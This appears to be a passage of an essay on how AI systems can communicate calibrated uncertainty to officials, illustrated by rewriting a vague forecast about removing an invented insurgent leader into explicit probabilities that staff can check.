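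Officials can rely too much on a machine's advice, which is called automation bias, or too little, which is called algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If officials resemble the public, a short introduction to AI might make some of them too trusting.

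How far an official should defer to an AI system's forecast depends on whether the official or the system has better evidence. Suppose the official thinks removal has a 60% chance of ending the fighting and the system's forecast is 20%. If the official has intercepted messages that the system lacks, in which commanders plan to surrender, adopting the system's figure would ignore that evidence. If both have only public reports, the official has no obvious reason to prefer 60%. Officials can make this comparison if they write down their own estimate and reasons before reading the system's forecast.

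### Rewriting an answer

Consider an invented case. Orven leads the Highland Front, a 12-year-old insurgency with about 3,000 fighters and a foreign sponsor. An official asks an AI system what would happen if the government removed him, and it replies:

> Removing Orven would probably end the insurgency. He founded the movement and is the only figure all its factions obey. Without him, they are likely to turn on one another.

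This answer sounds plausible, but "probably" means at least 55% on the ICD 203 scale. In Johnston's data, about 9% of insurgencies ended in a typical year, and his matched comparison suggests that successfully removing a leader raised that by 28 percentage points, to about 37%. His is the most favourable of the main studies, so none of them supports "probably" for an average insurgency, and the answer gives no evidence that this one is exceptional enough to justify it.

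A better answer might read as follows. All the estimates for the Highland Front are invented.

> If the government removes Orven, there is about a 20% chance that the fighting stops within a year, compared with about 10% if it leaves him in place. "Stops" means fewer than 50 deaths a month for six consecutive months, starting within the year. In this conflict, removal could plausibly change the chance by anything from −5 to +35 percentage points. Confidence in these estimates is low. They are based on 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders between 1975 and 2003, in which successful removals appeared to add about 28 points to the chance that a campaign ended that year. The estimate here is lower because some of those insurgencies were probably losing already, and because the Front has a foreign sponsor and an experienced deputy leader. The worst plausible outcome is a war with the sponsor.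 Its chance over the next year is about 2% with removal and 1% without, but removal could add anything from 0 to 4 points. There is also about a 30% chance, compared with 15% without removal, that civilian deaths double over the next six months as factions retaliate or compete. This system has a good record on yes-or-no questions about the next few months, but no scored record on the effects of removing leaders. Information about the succession would change the estimate most. The chance that the fighting stops after removal is about 12% if the factions have agreed on a successor and about 36% if they have not. The estimated chance that they have agreed is about two in three.

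An official's staff can check parts of this answer. For example, the weighted average of the two estimates about the succession should equal the main estimate, and it does: ⅔ × 12% + ⅓ × 36% = 20%. If it didn't, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

The answer also shows what waiting could be worth. If a wider war would be ten times as bad as peace would be good, removing Orven now has an expected value of zero, because the 10-point gain in the chance of peace offsets the 1-point rise in the risk of war. Removal looks worthwhile if the government first learns that there is no agreed successor, since the gain is then 26 points, but not if it learns that there is one, since the gain is then only 2 points. This assumes that the succession doesn't affect the risk of war.

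The cut from 28 points to 10 is a judgement, and another analyst might have cut less. But the official can see and dispute it, which wasn't possible with the word "probably". The 20% assumes that the removal succeeds. If an attempt had a 40% chance of success and a failed one changed nothing, ordering it would raise the chance of peace only from 10% to 14%.

### Whether busy officials would read it

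One objection is that people running a war don't have time to read five paragraphs of probabilities. Kent recalled that some important people never bothered to learn what his table was for, and that others laughed at it. Obama was willing to discuss probabilities at length but still found them confusing. The longer answer could also backfire if officials trust it more just because it is longer, as the readers in Steyvers's experiments did.

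The officers at the National War College, on the other hand, took in a probability and three statements about confidence from a single short paragraph. They were answering a survey with few distractions, so this doesn't show that a minister would read a full page. It does suggest that officials can use several kinds of uncertainty at once if the text is brief. ICD 203 asks for the main message at the start, and here that could take three sentences:

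> Removing Orven would raise the chance that the fighting stops within a year from about 10% to about 20%. It might also raise the risk of war with the Front's sponsor from about 1% to 2%. Confidence is low, mainly because nobody has tested this system on such questions and we don't know whether the Front has agreed on a successor.

The reference class, the ranges and the definition of "stops" can go on a second page for the official's staff. The chance without removal has to stay at the top, because an official who reads only "20%" can't tell whether removing Orven would help.
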